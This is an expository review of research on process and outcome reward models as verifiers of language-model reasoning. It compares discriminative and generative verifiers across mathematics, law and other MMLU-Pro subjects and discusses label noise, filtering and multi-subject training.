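If 40% of the generator's solutions are correct and the reward model accepts half of the wrong ones, accuracy cannot exceed 57%, however many solutions the generator writes. If the reward model instead rejects half of the correct solutions but accepts no wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of solutions grows. Real PRMs give graded scores, so this exact ceiling does not apply to them.

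Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of next steps, one correct and one wrong, that follow the same earlier steps. The PRM learns to score the correct step higher, with the same kind of loss as a preference reward model. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers made more by taking later steps from a solution and treating them as wrong next steps, because they come too early. When solving a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is a wrong next step if the simplification is still missing. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs.

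With PRISM, the PRM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps on PRMBench, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. A stricter cutoff could also trade one error for the other, but PRISM had the better trade-off across a range of cutoffs. The pairwise training was important, because a PRM trained with extra data and the usual loss still accepted 67.0% of wrong steps.

All the tests of PRISM used mathematics or code. In the test that Agrawal and colleagues call out-of-distribution, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote solutions to MATH problems. A different model wrote the solutions, but the subject was still mathematics, so the large gains there are little evidence of how PRISM would perform on law.

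Skewed labels are also unlikely to be the main reason for the failure in law. In Zeng and colleagues' multi-subject data, 440,217 of 487,380 steps (90.3%) are correct, a stronger skew than in PRM800K, yet the PRM trained on this data gained 7.93 points in law. The skew probably affects which mistakes a PRM makes when it lacks evidence, but the lack of evidence has other causes.

### Errors in different kinds of steps

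PRMs also find some kinds of error more easily than others. In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert 20 types of error into correct mathematics solutions and kept 2,995 of the results. They sorted the errors by six reasoning patterns. Each score below is the mean of two F1 measures, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps, averaged over the error types in that pattern.

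| Pattern | What the step does | Average position of first error | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Restates the problem | Step 1.5 | 60.1 | 64.9 |
| Decomposition | Splits it into smaller problems | Step 3.0 | 57.2 | 65.2 |
| Regather | Collects relevant facts and principles | Step 3.1 | 59.2 | 67.2 |
| Deduction | Draws a conclusion from premises | Step 5.4 | 71.0 | 78.9 |
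| Verification | Checks earlier steps | Step 6.9 | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Integration | Combines earlier conclusions | Step 7.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the PRM does badly on decomposition steps because they are rare in its training data, which is mostly deduction. If so, the same PRM would have trouble with legal arguments, which depend heavily on finding the relevant facts and rules.

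The table only partly supports this. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model not trained as a PRM, scores high and low on similar patterns, although its scores vary somewhat less, so some patterns may just be harder to judge. The position of the error also matters. The three patterns with the earliest errors have the three lowest scores, and Li and colleagues found that both models tend to flag errors later than they occur. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a low score comes from an unfamiliar pattern or an early error.

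Overcrediting is not universal. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recognised 90.8% of correct steps and 42.9% of wrong ones here, while Skywork-PRM-7B recognised 22.7% of correct steps and 93.0% of wrong ones. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM tended to flag errors too early.

### A different author

A PRM can become less useful even within mathematics when a different model generates the solutions. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) describes PRMs trained on a Mistral model's solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, then tested on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's solutions to problems from the same two datasets. The PRMs still helped, but accuracy on MATH rose more slowly with additional samples than it had with the Mistral model. This may be partly because a stronger generator leaves less room for improvement.

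Reasoning models are a more extreme case. Before answering, they write a long passage of thinking in which they try ideas, backtrack and check their work. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with three reasoning models and four standard mathematics models on three sets of mathematics problems. At each step, each model wrote five possible continuations and the PRM chose one.

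The four standard models improved on all three problem sets. DeepSeekMath-7B, for instance, went from 36% to 48% on MATH-500. The reasoning models got worse in eight of nine cases, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on OlympiadBench, which rose from 24% to 41.5%. That gain brings the average change over the nine cases to about zero. The PRM was therefore unreliable with reasoning models, but these results don't show that it usually does them serious harm.

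Dontsov and colleagues then looked for an explanation inside the PRM. They first used linear probes, which are simple regressions, to predict the PRM's final score for a step from the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. For text by standard models, the early layers predicted almost nothing, and predictions became good only in the second half of the network. For text by reasoning models, the probes explained more than 60% of the variation in scores from the second layer onwards. Early layers mostly hold information about words and formatting, so the PRM seems to score text by reasoning models largely on those features.

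The second tool was a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can look at the passages that activate a feature and guess what it detects. Dontsov and colleagues used 32,768 features, with 60 active at a time, and found 50 in a middle layer that were much more active on text written by reasoning models. Forty of these responded to things like white space, punctuation and special characters, and the other 10 responded to mathematical content.

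This result does not establish that formatting drives the PRM's score. Both groups of models were solving mathematics problems, so features for mathematical content would be active on both kinds of text, and a search for differences would leave them out. The 80% is a share of the features that distinguish the two kinds of text, not of the features behind the PRM's score. A causal test would change the formatting or switch off those features, and Dontsov and colleagues report no such test. The probe result is also inconclusive, because a score can be easy to predict and still be right.

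Other results with reasoning models are more favourable to PRMs. Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 answers from DeepSeek-R1 to each of their law questions and used their multi-subject PRM to weight the votes. The PRM had seen law in training, but only in solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Weighted voting with this PRM still did slightly better than majority voting, and it also did better than weighted voting with the mathematics PRM. They call the finding preliminary, and with 145 questions a slight gain amounts to very few answers.

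The selection method may explain much of the disagreement. Weighted voting falls back on the majority answer when scores are uninformative. A PRM that picks every step has no such protection, so a bias towards certain formatting can affect the solution repeatedly.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, make a comparison that helps separate the effect of a solution's author from that of its subject. For each reasoning model, they trained a very small scorer that reads the model's activations at the end of each step. The training data was 10,000 solutions to problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. Half the solutions were correct, and every step was labeled by whether the final answer was correct. They then compared this scorer with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the same sets of 64 solutions per question. AIME is also a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond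 consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Generator and test | Majority voting, % correct | Weighted by PRM | Weighted by small scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 68.1 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
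| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.1 | 66.4 | 68.5 |

The PRM gained an average of 1.3 points on the mathematics tests, where only the author was unfamiliar, but showed no average gain on the science questions, where the subject was also new. Each competition result comes from four runs of 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is three more correct answers out of 120.

The small scorer did better in all six rows. Part of its lead may come from training on the same model it evaluates, but it also has access to activations, which a text-based PRM lacks. Its own results show the effect of the subject more clearly, because the model it evaluates stays the same. It gained 4.4 points on average in mathematics but only 1.3 in science, so even a scorer trained on the model it evaluates seems to lose most of its advantage when the subject changes.

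## Scoring each step or the whole solution outside mathematics

Apart from what a PRM learned from its training data, scoring every step separately could itself be a handicap. It requires step labels, which are hard to get right outside mathematics, and gives the model many chances to misjudge a solution. An ORM needs no step labels and judges each solution only once. Lee and colleagues trained both types on the same solutions, first in mathematics and then across the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro. Step scores had an advantage in mathematics, but it disappeared across the wider set.

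### Verifiers that write a critique first

Most of the reward models described so far are discriminative, meaning that they read a solution and output a number directly. A generative verifier first writes a critique and then gives a verdict in words. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model to check a solution in writing and then answer the question "Is the answer correct?" The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes". Two critiques of the same solution can disagree, so they sample several and average the results:

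$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, v^{(i)})$$

Here $x$ is the question with its solution, and $v^{(i)}$ is the *i*-th of $M$ critiques.

One example is a word problem about a man who replaces cable television with streaming services. Two of the services normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair, but the solution counts $8 for both instead of $16. A discriminative ORM scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the price of the pair, detected the mismatch and scored the solution 0.0015.

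This is a generative ORM, because it gives one verdict on the whole solution. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a generative PRM, whose critique marks each step as correct or incorrect. They trained it on only 1,000 critiques of mathematics solutions, then tested it on physics and code. It beat a discriminative PRM trained on all of PRM800K by 8 points on 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems. This is weak evidence that writing a critique helps a PRM outside its training subject, because the leads amount to about seven questions and nine programs, and physics and code are fairly close to mathematics.

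Developers have no large stock of human critiques to train on, so they use consensus filtering. A strong language model critiques solutions whose labels are already known, and developers keep the critiques that agree with the labels. For a generative ORM, the critique's final verdict has to match the answer key. This is a loose filter, since a critic that guesses "yes" or "no" is right half the time. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues therefore showed the critic a reference solution while it wrote the training critiques.

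The filter for a generative PRM is much stricter, because the verdicts on all steps up to the first error must match the step labels. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule in mathematics and discarded about 51% of its data. Strict filtering can still help in mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues trained one generative PRM on 65,000 critiques filtered by step labels and another on 128,000 filtered by final answers, and the PRM trained on the smaller set was the better verifier.

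### The four-way comparison

Lee and colleagues trained discriminative and generative versions of both an ORM and a PRM, using the same base model for all four in each comparison. They trained on PRM800K for mathematics and, for the other subjects, on the auto-labelled data of Zeng and colleagues, which contains 84,098 solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions. The language model QwQ-32B wrote four critiques of each solution. After filtering, 171,780 critiques remained for training the generative ORM and 94,156 for the generative PRM.

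The generative ORM is also prompted to check the solution step by step, so it evaluates the reasoning as well as the answer. It is still an outcome model because its training critiques are selected only by their verdict on the answer, and because it can continue past a mistake, whereas the generative PRM stops at the first step it labels wrong.

In mathematics, the results mostly matched earlier work. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM at choosing among solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and the smaller of two ORMs did worse than majority voting. Both generative verifiers beat both discriminative ones, but the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM, so scoring each step was better only among the discriminative models.

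For the wider test, five language models each wrote solutions to 2,063 MMLU-Pro questions, and the verifiers chose one solution out of 16 by best-of-*N*. These are the results in percent correct, with verifiers built on a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Solutions written by | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
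| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |

The two discriminative models are never more than about 0.8 points apart. The generative ORM scores highest in every row, 2 to 5 points ahead of the runner-up. Two points are about 41 questions here, and the same pattern appeared with two other base models, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

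The generative PRM trails the generative ORM by 2.2 to 5.6 points with all five generators. It comes last among the verifiers with three of them but beats both discriminative models with the other two, so Lee and colleagues are somewhat harsh in calling it uncompetitive.

Lee and colleagues then tested the same verifiers on three other benchmarks without further training. The generative ORM did best on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. On MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exam questions), both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones. On these two exam benchmarks, the generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions by SmolLM3-3B and roughly matched it on solutions by gemma-2-9b-it. Lee and colleagues left out the other three generators because they did so badly on these exams.

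The verifiers were not trained on these exams, but their MMLU-Pro training data covers the same subjects, law and health. In a separate test, training on only one subject lowered performance slightly for the generative verifiers and a lot for the discriminative ones.

### How errors add up over a long solution

Lee and colleagues' first explanation is the length of the solutions. Suppose a PRM wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, and one flagged step is enough to reject a solution. If the mistakes are independent, the PRM accepts a correct solution of *T* steps with probability $0.97^T$, which is 0.86 for 5 steps, 0.65 for 14 and 0.40 for 30. It judges individual steps equally well in all three cases, but it rejects 60% of the correct 30-step solutions.

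Lee and colleagues turn this idea into theorems. They take the true probability that a solution is correct to be a product, $f = u_1 u_2 \cdots u_T$, where $u_t$ is the probability that step *t* is right given that all earlier steps are. The PRM estimates each factor as $\hat{u}_t$ and multiplies the estimates to get $\hat{f}$. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the PRM's errors on individual steps add up:

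$$\log \hat{f} - \log f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t \right)$$

For a discriminative PRM, they prove that

$$E\left[(\log \hat{f} - \log f)^2\right] \geq (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a minimum for the average variance of the step errors. Errors up to *k* steps apart may partly cancel, with a covariance no lower than $-\rho$, while errors further apart are uncorrelated.

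The proof starts from the fact that the expected squared error is at least the variance of the summed errors. That variance equals the sum of the individual variances, which is at least $\sigma^2 T$, plus twice the sum of the covariances over all pairs of steps. At most $kT$ pairs are close enough to be correlated, so negative covariances can reduce the variance by at most $2k\rho T$.

With $\sigma^2$ = 0.04, *k* = 2 and $\rho$ = 0.005, the lower bound is 0.02 per step. A typical error is then at least a factor of about 1.4 over 5 steps and 2.2 over 30. The bound is higher for a generative PRM because the random choice of critique adds variance at each step.

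The matching theorem for ORMs gives an error bound that does not depend on solution length. This result is less informative because Lee and colleagues assume that the variance of the ORM's error stays bounded however long the solution is, and the theorem then adds the squared bias to that variance. Experiments are needed to test whether a real ORM scores long solutions as reliably as short ones.

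The PRM theorems also fit the experiments poorly. They assume that the step scores are multiplied, but the discriminative PRM in the experiments uses the lowest step score. The minimum depends on one step, so errors don't add up across steps and the proof doesn't apply. A longer solution still gives the PRM more chances to produce one very low score by mistake, but this error doesn't grow with length in the way the theorems describe. Multiplying the scores gave results within half a point of taking the minimum, so the theorems' accumulated error probably wasn't the main problem.

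The measurements support the length explanation for one of the two PRMs, the generative one. Lee and colleagues sorted solutions into eight groups by length, from 1–2 steps to 14–162 steps, and measured how well each verifier judged the final answer. Both PRMs fell behind the ORMs as length increased. They also correlated the average number of steps in each subject category with each verifier's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative PRM and −0.058 for the discriminative PRM, against 0.399 and 0.316 for the generative and discriminative ORMs. With 14 categories, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 in either direction could easily be chance, and only the generative PRM's is stronger than that.

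### Wrong steps and right answers

A PRM that rejects a solution at its first wrong step will also reject one that corrects the error and reaches the right answer. The usual training loss encourages this because it stops at the first error, so the PRM is never trained on recoveries.

To test this, Lee and colleagues selected the solutions in *ProcessBench* that have at least one wrong step but a correct final answer, which they call "aha" chains. These make up 15.3% of the benchmark. Both ORMs did better than both PRMs at judging them. Increasing the base model from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because the larger PRMs had learned the rule about first errors more thoroughly.

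The ORMs might have recognised the right answers from memory. To check this, Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each solution and replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores fell sharply, and fell further for larger ORMs, so these models do use the intermediate steps.

This test is weaker evidence about self-correction than it appears. A solution qualifies if it has a wrong step and a right answer, whether or not it fixes the mistake. Many of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck, especially on olympiad problems. Every selected solution also counts as correct, so a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score.

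For the mathematics ORMs, Lee and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if all its steps were correct. An ORM that accepts an "aha" chain therefore contradicts its training labels, and some of its apparent success may be a failure to detect errors.

A cleaner test comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*. They compared solutions without any errors to solutions that make a mistake and then correct it, all with the right final answer. The figures are the shares that each PRM accepted:

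| PRM | Solutions without errors | Self-correcting solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 79% | 27% |

The problem is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on the PRM, and the best of the three loses only ten points.

It is also unclear how often self-correction matters outside mathematics. Lee and colleagues ran their test on *ProcessBench*, which has human step labels, but not on MMLU-Pro, because its automatic labels are too unreliable. Their evidence on "aha" chains therefore comes entirely from mathematics, where the discriminative PRM beat its ORM counterpart anyway. Even models that often re-examine their work may not correct much. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that when reasoning models review a solution after reaching a first answer, they mostly confirm that answer.

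An ORM's tolerance of wrong steps can lead it to approve false statements, as one of Lee and colleagues' training examples shows. The question is whether a shopper has a legal duty to warn a stranger about a falling display case. The solution correctly answers that she has none, but it says along the way that "Good Samaritan" laws protect people who fail to help, when they protect people who do help. The critique describes the laws correctly but doesn't point out the solution's error, and it ends with "Yes". The filter kept this critique because the answer was right, so the generative ORM was trained to approve a solution containing a false statement of law.

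### Noisy labels and discarded critiques

The step labels for the MMLU-Pro data come from a language model, while the ORM's labels come from an answer key. A solution also has many step labels and only one outcome label. If 5% of step labels are wrong, independently of each other, a ten-step solution has about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong label.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of label noise by randomly flipping step labels in PRM800K and retraining the PRMs. They varied the share of affected solutions and the chance of flipping each label. On GSM8K, the discriminative PRM got much worse as the noise increased, while the generative PRM held up well. Label noise is therefore a plausible reason why the discriminative PRM loses its advantage outside mathematics. But an auto-labeller's mistakes are systematic. If it misapplies a rule of evidence, it will mislabel every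 step that uses the rule, and more data of the same kind will not average out those errors.

The generative PRM resists noise in mathematics but has weak results on MMLU-Pro. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if a critic and an auto-labeller agree on every step. If the two agree on 90% of steps, they will agree on every step 59% of the time for a 5-step solution, but only 4% of the time for a 30-step solution. The filter therefore removes long solutions far more often than short ones.

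On MMLU-Pro, 28.0% of critiques passed the filter for the generative PRM and 51.1% passed the one for the generative ORM. In engineering, only 13.5% passed the generative PRM's filter. Lee and colleagues measured the resulting shift in solution length with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of lengths must move to match another. Before filtering, the distance between training and test solutions was 0.2 steps. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative ORM and 3.1 for the generative PRM, and it reached 12.7 for the generative PRM in engineering. In mathematics, however, the filter brought the generative PRM's training solutions closer to the test solutions.

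The generative PRM tended to gain less over majority voting in subjects with a larger shift (correlation −0.625). The other three verifiers showed no clear relationship between shift and gain. The −0.625 correlation is not independent of the earlier −0.608 correlation between length and gain, because the filter removes the most training examples in subjects with long solutions. Either the length of the test solutions or the lack of long training examples could produce both correlations.

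Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the filter by no longer requiring a critique of a wrong solution to stop at the same step as the label. The share of critiques that passed rose from 28.0% to 45.5%, and the length shift shrank by about a third. On the solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, compared with 70.0% for the generative ORM. This counts against their explanation, because removing a third of the shift should have helped more if the shift were the main cause.

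The format of the critique is a likelier explanation for the remaining five points than label noise, since the relaxed rule also relies more on the answer key than on the step labels. A generative PRM that stops at the first step it judges incorrect can't revise that judgment after reading the rest. Khalifa and colleagues noticed a related weakness in their model, which reads on after an error but was more likely to mark the following steps as incorrect once it had marked one that way.

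### Whether better labels could rescue step scores

If noisy labels are a main cause of the problem, cleaner labels should restore the PRM's advantage. Lee and colleagues tried relabeling the steps in the MMLU-Pro data with Gemini 2.0 Flash. This replaced about 60% of the labels, partly because of a parsing problem. The discriminative PRM improved from 65.6% to 66.6% and the generative PRM from 64.3% to 64.8%. The new labels would have put the discriminative PRM about a point ahead of the discriminative ORM but 3.4 points behind the generative ORM. This test is limited because one language model was correcting another, and expert labels might improve the results more.

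Yang and colleagues changed the labelling rule. In their data, a step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong, but a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach counts as right. A PRM trained on 1.7 million such labels selected correct solutions to 81.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the next-best PRM. They scored each solution by its last step, which suits the new labels because using the lowest step score would still penalize a solution for an early mistake that it later corrects. On the AIME 2024 competition, their PRM only tied with *Math-Shepherd*.

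Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, start from Monte Carlo labels, which can credit a wrong step because a later step repaired it. In the first stage, a language model checks each successful continuation for an explicit correction of the step in question, and any continuation that contains one counts as a failure for that step. In the second stage, they train a process reward model and use it to rescore its training data. Where the model's score differs from a label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. They then train again, for three rounds in all, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

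These changes improved error detection much more than they improved the choice of solutions. Average F1 on *ProcessBench* rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. Accuracy in choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose only from 71.5% to 75.9%, and majority voting already reached 75.8%. The first stage's labels were also still noisy, with only about 70% of steps labelled correctly on a human-labelled test set.

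It is doubtful whether the second stage would work in law or history, because it relies on the PRM usually being right when it strongly disagrees with a label. That assumption is reasonable for a mathematics model checking mathematics, but a PRM that had learned a legal rule incorrectly would replace correct labels with wrong ones, and each round of training would reinforce the error. Xie and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics.

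Another approach is to keep the noisy labels but record how reliable each one is. Three successes in four continuations and 48 in 64 both give a Monte Carlo label of 0.75, although the second is much more certain. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a PRM that outputs a measure of reliability along with each score. This handles uncertainty from small samples, but it would not reveal that an auto-labeller is wrong about the subject.

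Step scores can still be useful outside mathematics. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) reports that training a language model further on medical questions, with a PRM's scores as the reward, brought its average accuracy to 72.4%. This worked better than rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority answer, but the comparison doesn't show whether an ORM would have done better still.

### What the generative ORM costs, and what it was tested on

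The generative ORM is accurate but slow. In the MMLU-Pro tests, it took 0.0571 seconds per solution to write ten critiques, compared with 0.0005 seconds for either discriminative model. The generative PRM took less time, 0.0306 seconds, because it stops early. Scoring 16 solutions takes the generative ORM about 0.9 seconds and a discriminative model less than 0.01 seconds.

Using the discriminative ORM's speed to score more solutions would probably not close its gap with the generative ORM. With solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the generative ORM reached 67.8% when choosing among 8, while the discriminative ORM reached 65.4% when choosing among 16. Lee and colleagues recommend the generative ORM for mixed subjects and long solutions, and discriminative models where speed matters. They recommend the discriminative PRM in particular when solutions are short and step labels are clean.

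Lee and colleagues also name several limits of their study. They trained all four verifiers to imitate labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, updated only a small set of added weights, and gave the verifiers no tools such as search. The training settings matter somewhat, since the discriminative models scored about 2 points lower in an early trial with different ones. But when the researchers varied the learning rate and the number of added weights for both PRMs, accuracy at 16 solutions changed by between −1.5 and +0.5 points, far too little to match the generative ORM. The lack of tools may matter more in law and medicine, where a verifier could look up the rule or the drug that a step mentions.

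A more basic limit is that all of these comparisons measure whether the chosen solution has the right final answer, which is what an ORM learns to predict. Zhang and colleagues had warned, in their comparison of label sources, that optimising PRMs for best-of-*N* pushes them towards judging outcomes instead of steps. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, therefore counts a solution as correct only if both its answer and its derivation are right.

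For multiple-choice law questions, the evidence favours the generative ORM. None of the tests on law measured whether each rule in a written argument is stated correctly, which a lawyer needs to know before relying on the argument.

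## Training on many subjects at once

The most direct remedy for a PRM trained only on mathematics is to train it on other subjects too. Zeng and colleagues did this with VersaPRM, which gained 7.93 points on law questions. Its training data includes law, so that gain does not show how it would do in a subject it was not trained on. Lee and colleagues used the same data for their four verifiers.

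### Building the dataset

Zeng and colleagues drew 5,750 training questions from MMLU-Pro, up to 500 per subject, and kept them separate from the test questions. Eleven of the 14 subjects had more than 400 training questions each, but philosophy had only 199, computer science 110 and history 81.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question. Its prompt contained five worked examples of the required format, which had a blank line between steps and the letter of the chosen answer at the end. The team dropped solutions that ran past 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) or had no readable answer, which left 84,098 of the 92,000. Subjects with long calculations lost the most. Engineering kept about 12 solutions per question, while psychology kept nearly all 16.

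Next, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct looked for the first bad step in each solution. It found none in 36,935 solutions and at least one in 47,163.

Two of the labelling rules matter outside mathematics. A step counts as bad if it contradicts the answer key, so a solution with a wrong answer should nearly always contain a bad step. The step labels therefore carry much of the information that an ORM learns from. A step also counts as bad if it takes a lot of effort to check, for example because it relies on an obscure reference. Under this rule, a step in a correct legal argument would be labelled bad if it cited a little-known statute.

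The team's hand check agreed with 83% of the "all correct" verdicts and 70% of the others, which implies an accuracy of about 75% for the whole dataset. But the 83% represents 25 of only 30 solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%. The 30 questions also include only about two per subject, too few to show whether the law labels are better or worse than the chemistry labels. Training weighted all solutions equally, regardless of how reliable their labels were.

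Removing the step definitions and the answer key from the prompt cut agreement to 7% on the "all correct" solutions, but only from 70% to 62% on the others. Without that information, the labeller apparently finds errors in almost every solution, correct or not.

### What the new data added

VersaPRM started from the Llama-based PRM that Zeng and colleagues had trained on PRM800K, so comparing the two shows what the multi-subject data contributed. The table shows how many points each PRM gains over majority voting when used for weighted voting over 16 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

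| Subject | Training questions | Gain before multi-subject training | Gain after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 500 | +0.97 | +7.93 | 6.96 |
| Chemistry | 500 | +1.80 | +7.46 | 5.66 |
| Mathematics | 500 | +3.00 | +6.47 | 3.47 |
| Physics | 500 | +2.94 | +6.34 | 3.40 |
| Biology | 417 | +1.00 | +4.62 | 3.62 |
| Philosophy | 199 | +0.47 | +4.30 | 3.83 |
| Engineering | 500 | +0.60 | +3.60 | 3.00 |
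| Other | 500 | +1.54 | +3.47 | 1.93 |
| Business | 489 | +1.28 | +3.16 | 1.88 |
| Psychology | 498 | +0.27 | +2.93 | 2.66 |
| Computer science | 110 | +0.60 | +2.80 | 2.20 |
| Economics | 500 | +0.40 | +2.27 | 1.87 |
| Health | 456 | +1.14 | +2.14 | 1.00 |
| History | 81 | +0.67 | +1.47 | 0.80 |

Every subject improved. Over the whole test, the gain rose from 1.01 to 4.07 points, an increase of about 63 correct answers out of 2,059. In the nine categories furthest from mathematics, the gain rose from 0.86 to 3.31 points.

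The law gain of 7.93 points is impressive, but it amounts to only 11 or 12 questions out of 145. If weighting the votes had changed the outcome on 25 law questions, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, a net gain of at least 11 would occur about one time in fifty. Law also has the highest of the 14 gains, and the highest of several noisy figures is usually partly due to luck. The average gain over all subjects is a more reliable estimate of how much the data can help.

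The table shows only a weak correlation between the number of training questions in a subject and how much the PRM improved in it (about 0.3, which could easily be chance with 14 subjects). The new data added an average of 2.3 points in the three subjects with fewer than 200 training questions and 3.2 points in the other eleven. Either the other subjects' data helped those three, or a modest number of questions from a subject is enough.

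VersaPRM also did well under selection rules that protect less against bad scores. Under best-of-*N*, it beat majority voting in mathematics, the neighbouring sciences and the distant subjects, whereas the mathematics PRMs had failed to do so outside mathematics.

Zeng and colleagues also used VersaPRM to guide the language model as it wrote solutions. In beam search, the language model writes several first steps, the PRM keeps the best few, and the model continues each of those in several ways. With 16 partial solutions and a width of 4, for example, the PRM keeps four and the model writes four continuations of each. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible steps and divides the search between promising branches and rarely tried ones. Across all subjects, both methods beat majority voting, and both worked better with VersaPRM than with the PRM it started from.

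Training on a subject does not guarantee useful scores in it. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes a standard PRM built on a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained on the same data. On health questions, it picked the right answer 60.7% of the time when choosing from 16 solutions and 57.1% when choosing from 64. Majority voting over 16 solutions reached 63.4% on Zeng and colleagues' version of the test. The PRM was also slightly below majority voting in history, but above it in biology, business and physics.

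### Starting points and invented errors

Zeng and colleagues conclude that earlier training on mathematics helps a PRM make better use of multi-subject data. But skipping the PRM800K stage hurt performance only in mathematics, so a simpler explanation is that training on more mathematics labels improves performance in mathematics.

VersaPRM was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. A version that updated every weight did worse. Zeng and colleagues suspect that they chose poor settings for that version and that it fitted the training data too closely.

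They also tried adding more examples of bad reasoning. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a correct solution and two error types chosen at random from five, and it rewrote one step to contain one of those errors. The five types were contradicting an earlier step, introducing something irrelevant, stating a false fact, making a false assumption and misreading the question. This produced 73,829 wrong steps, more than the 47,163 in the original data.

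The invented errors brought no significant improvement overall, although according to an appendix to the paper, they could help under weighted voting in the subjects furthest from mathematics. If the team added all of them, the share of wrong steps in the training data rose from about 10% to 22%. The small effect of such a large change is further evidence that the excess of correct steps is not the main problem outside mathematics. The invented errors may also differ from the mistakes that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes on its own.

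### Variety or familiarity

VersaPRM's training and test questions have the same format, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the solutions to both. The PRM might therefore have improved by adapting to that format and that model's solutions, without learning anything about law or biology.

To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained two more PRMs from the same starting point. One learned only from the mathematics part of the new data, and the other from a random sample of the same size drawn from all subjects. If familiarity with the format were the whole explanation, the two should do equally well. The PRM trained on the random sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better even in mathematics.

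This is good evidence that the subject matter of the training data makes a difference. But the comparison is uneven because both PRMs had already been trained on mathematics from PRM800K, so only the mixed-subject PRM was given new subjects, 13 in all. Comparing it with a PRM given an equally large set from psychology or law alone would be a fairer test of variety.

The mathematics result is more surprising. The mathematics part has 500 questions, while a random selection of that size would include only about 43 mathematics questions. Replacing most of the mathematics questions with other subjects did no harm, so some of what the PRM learned from those subjects must have been useful in mathematics too. But the PRM already knew mathematics from PRM800K. The random selection would also include about 43 law questions and seven history questions, so the PRM had seen every subject on which the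 researchers tested it.

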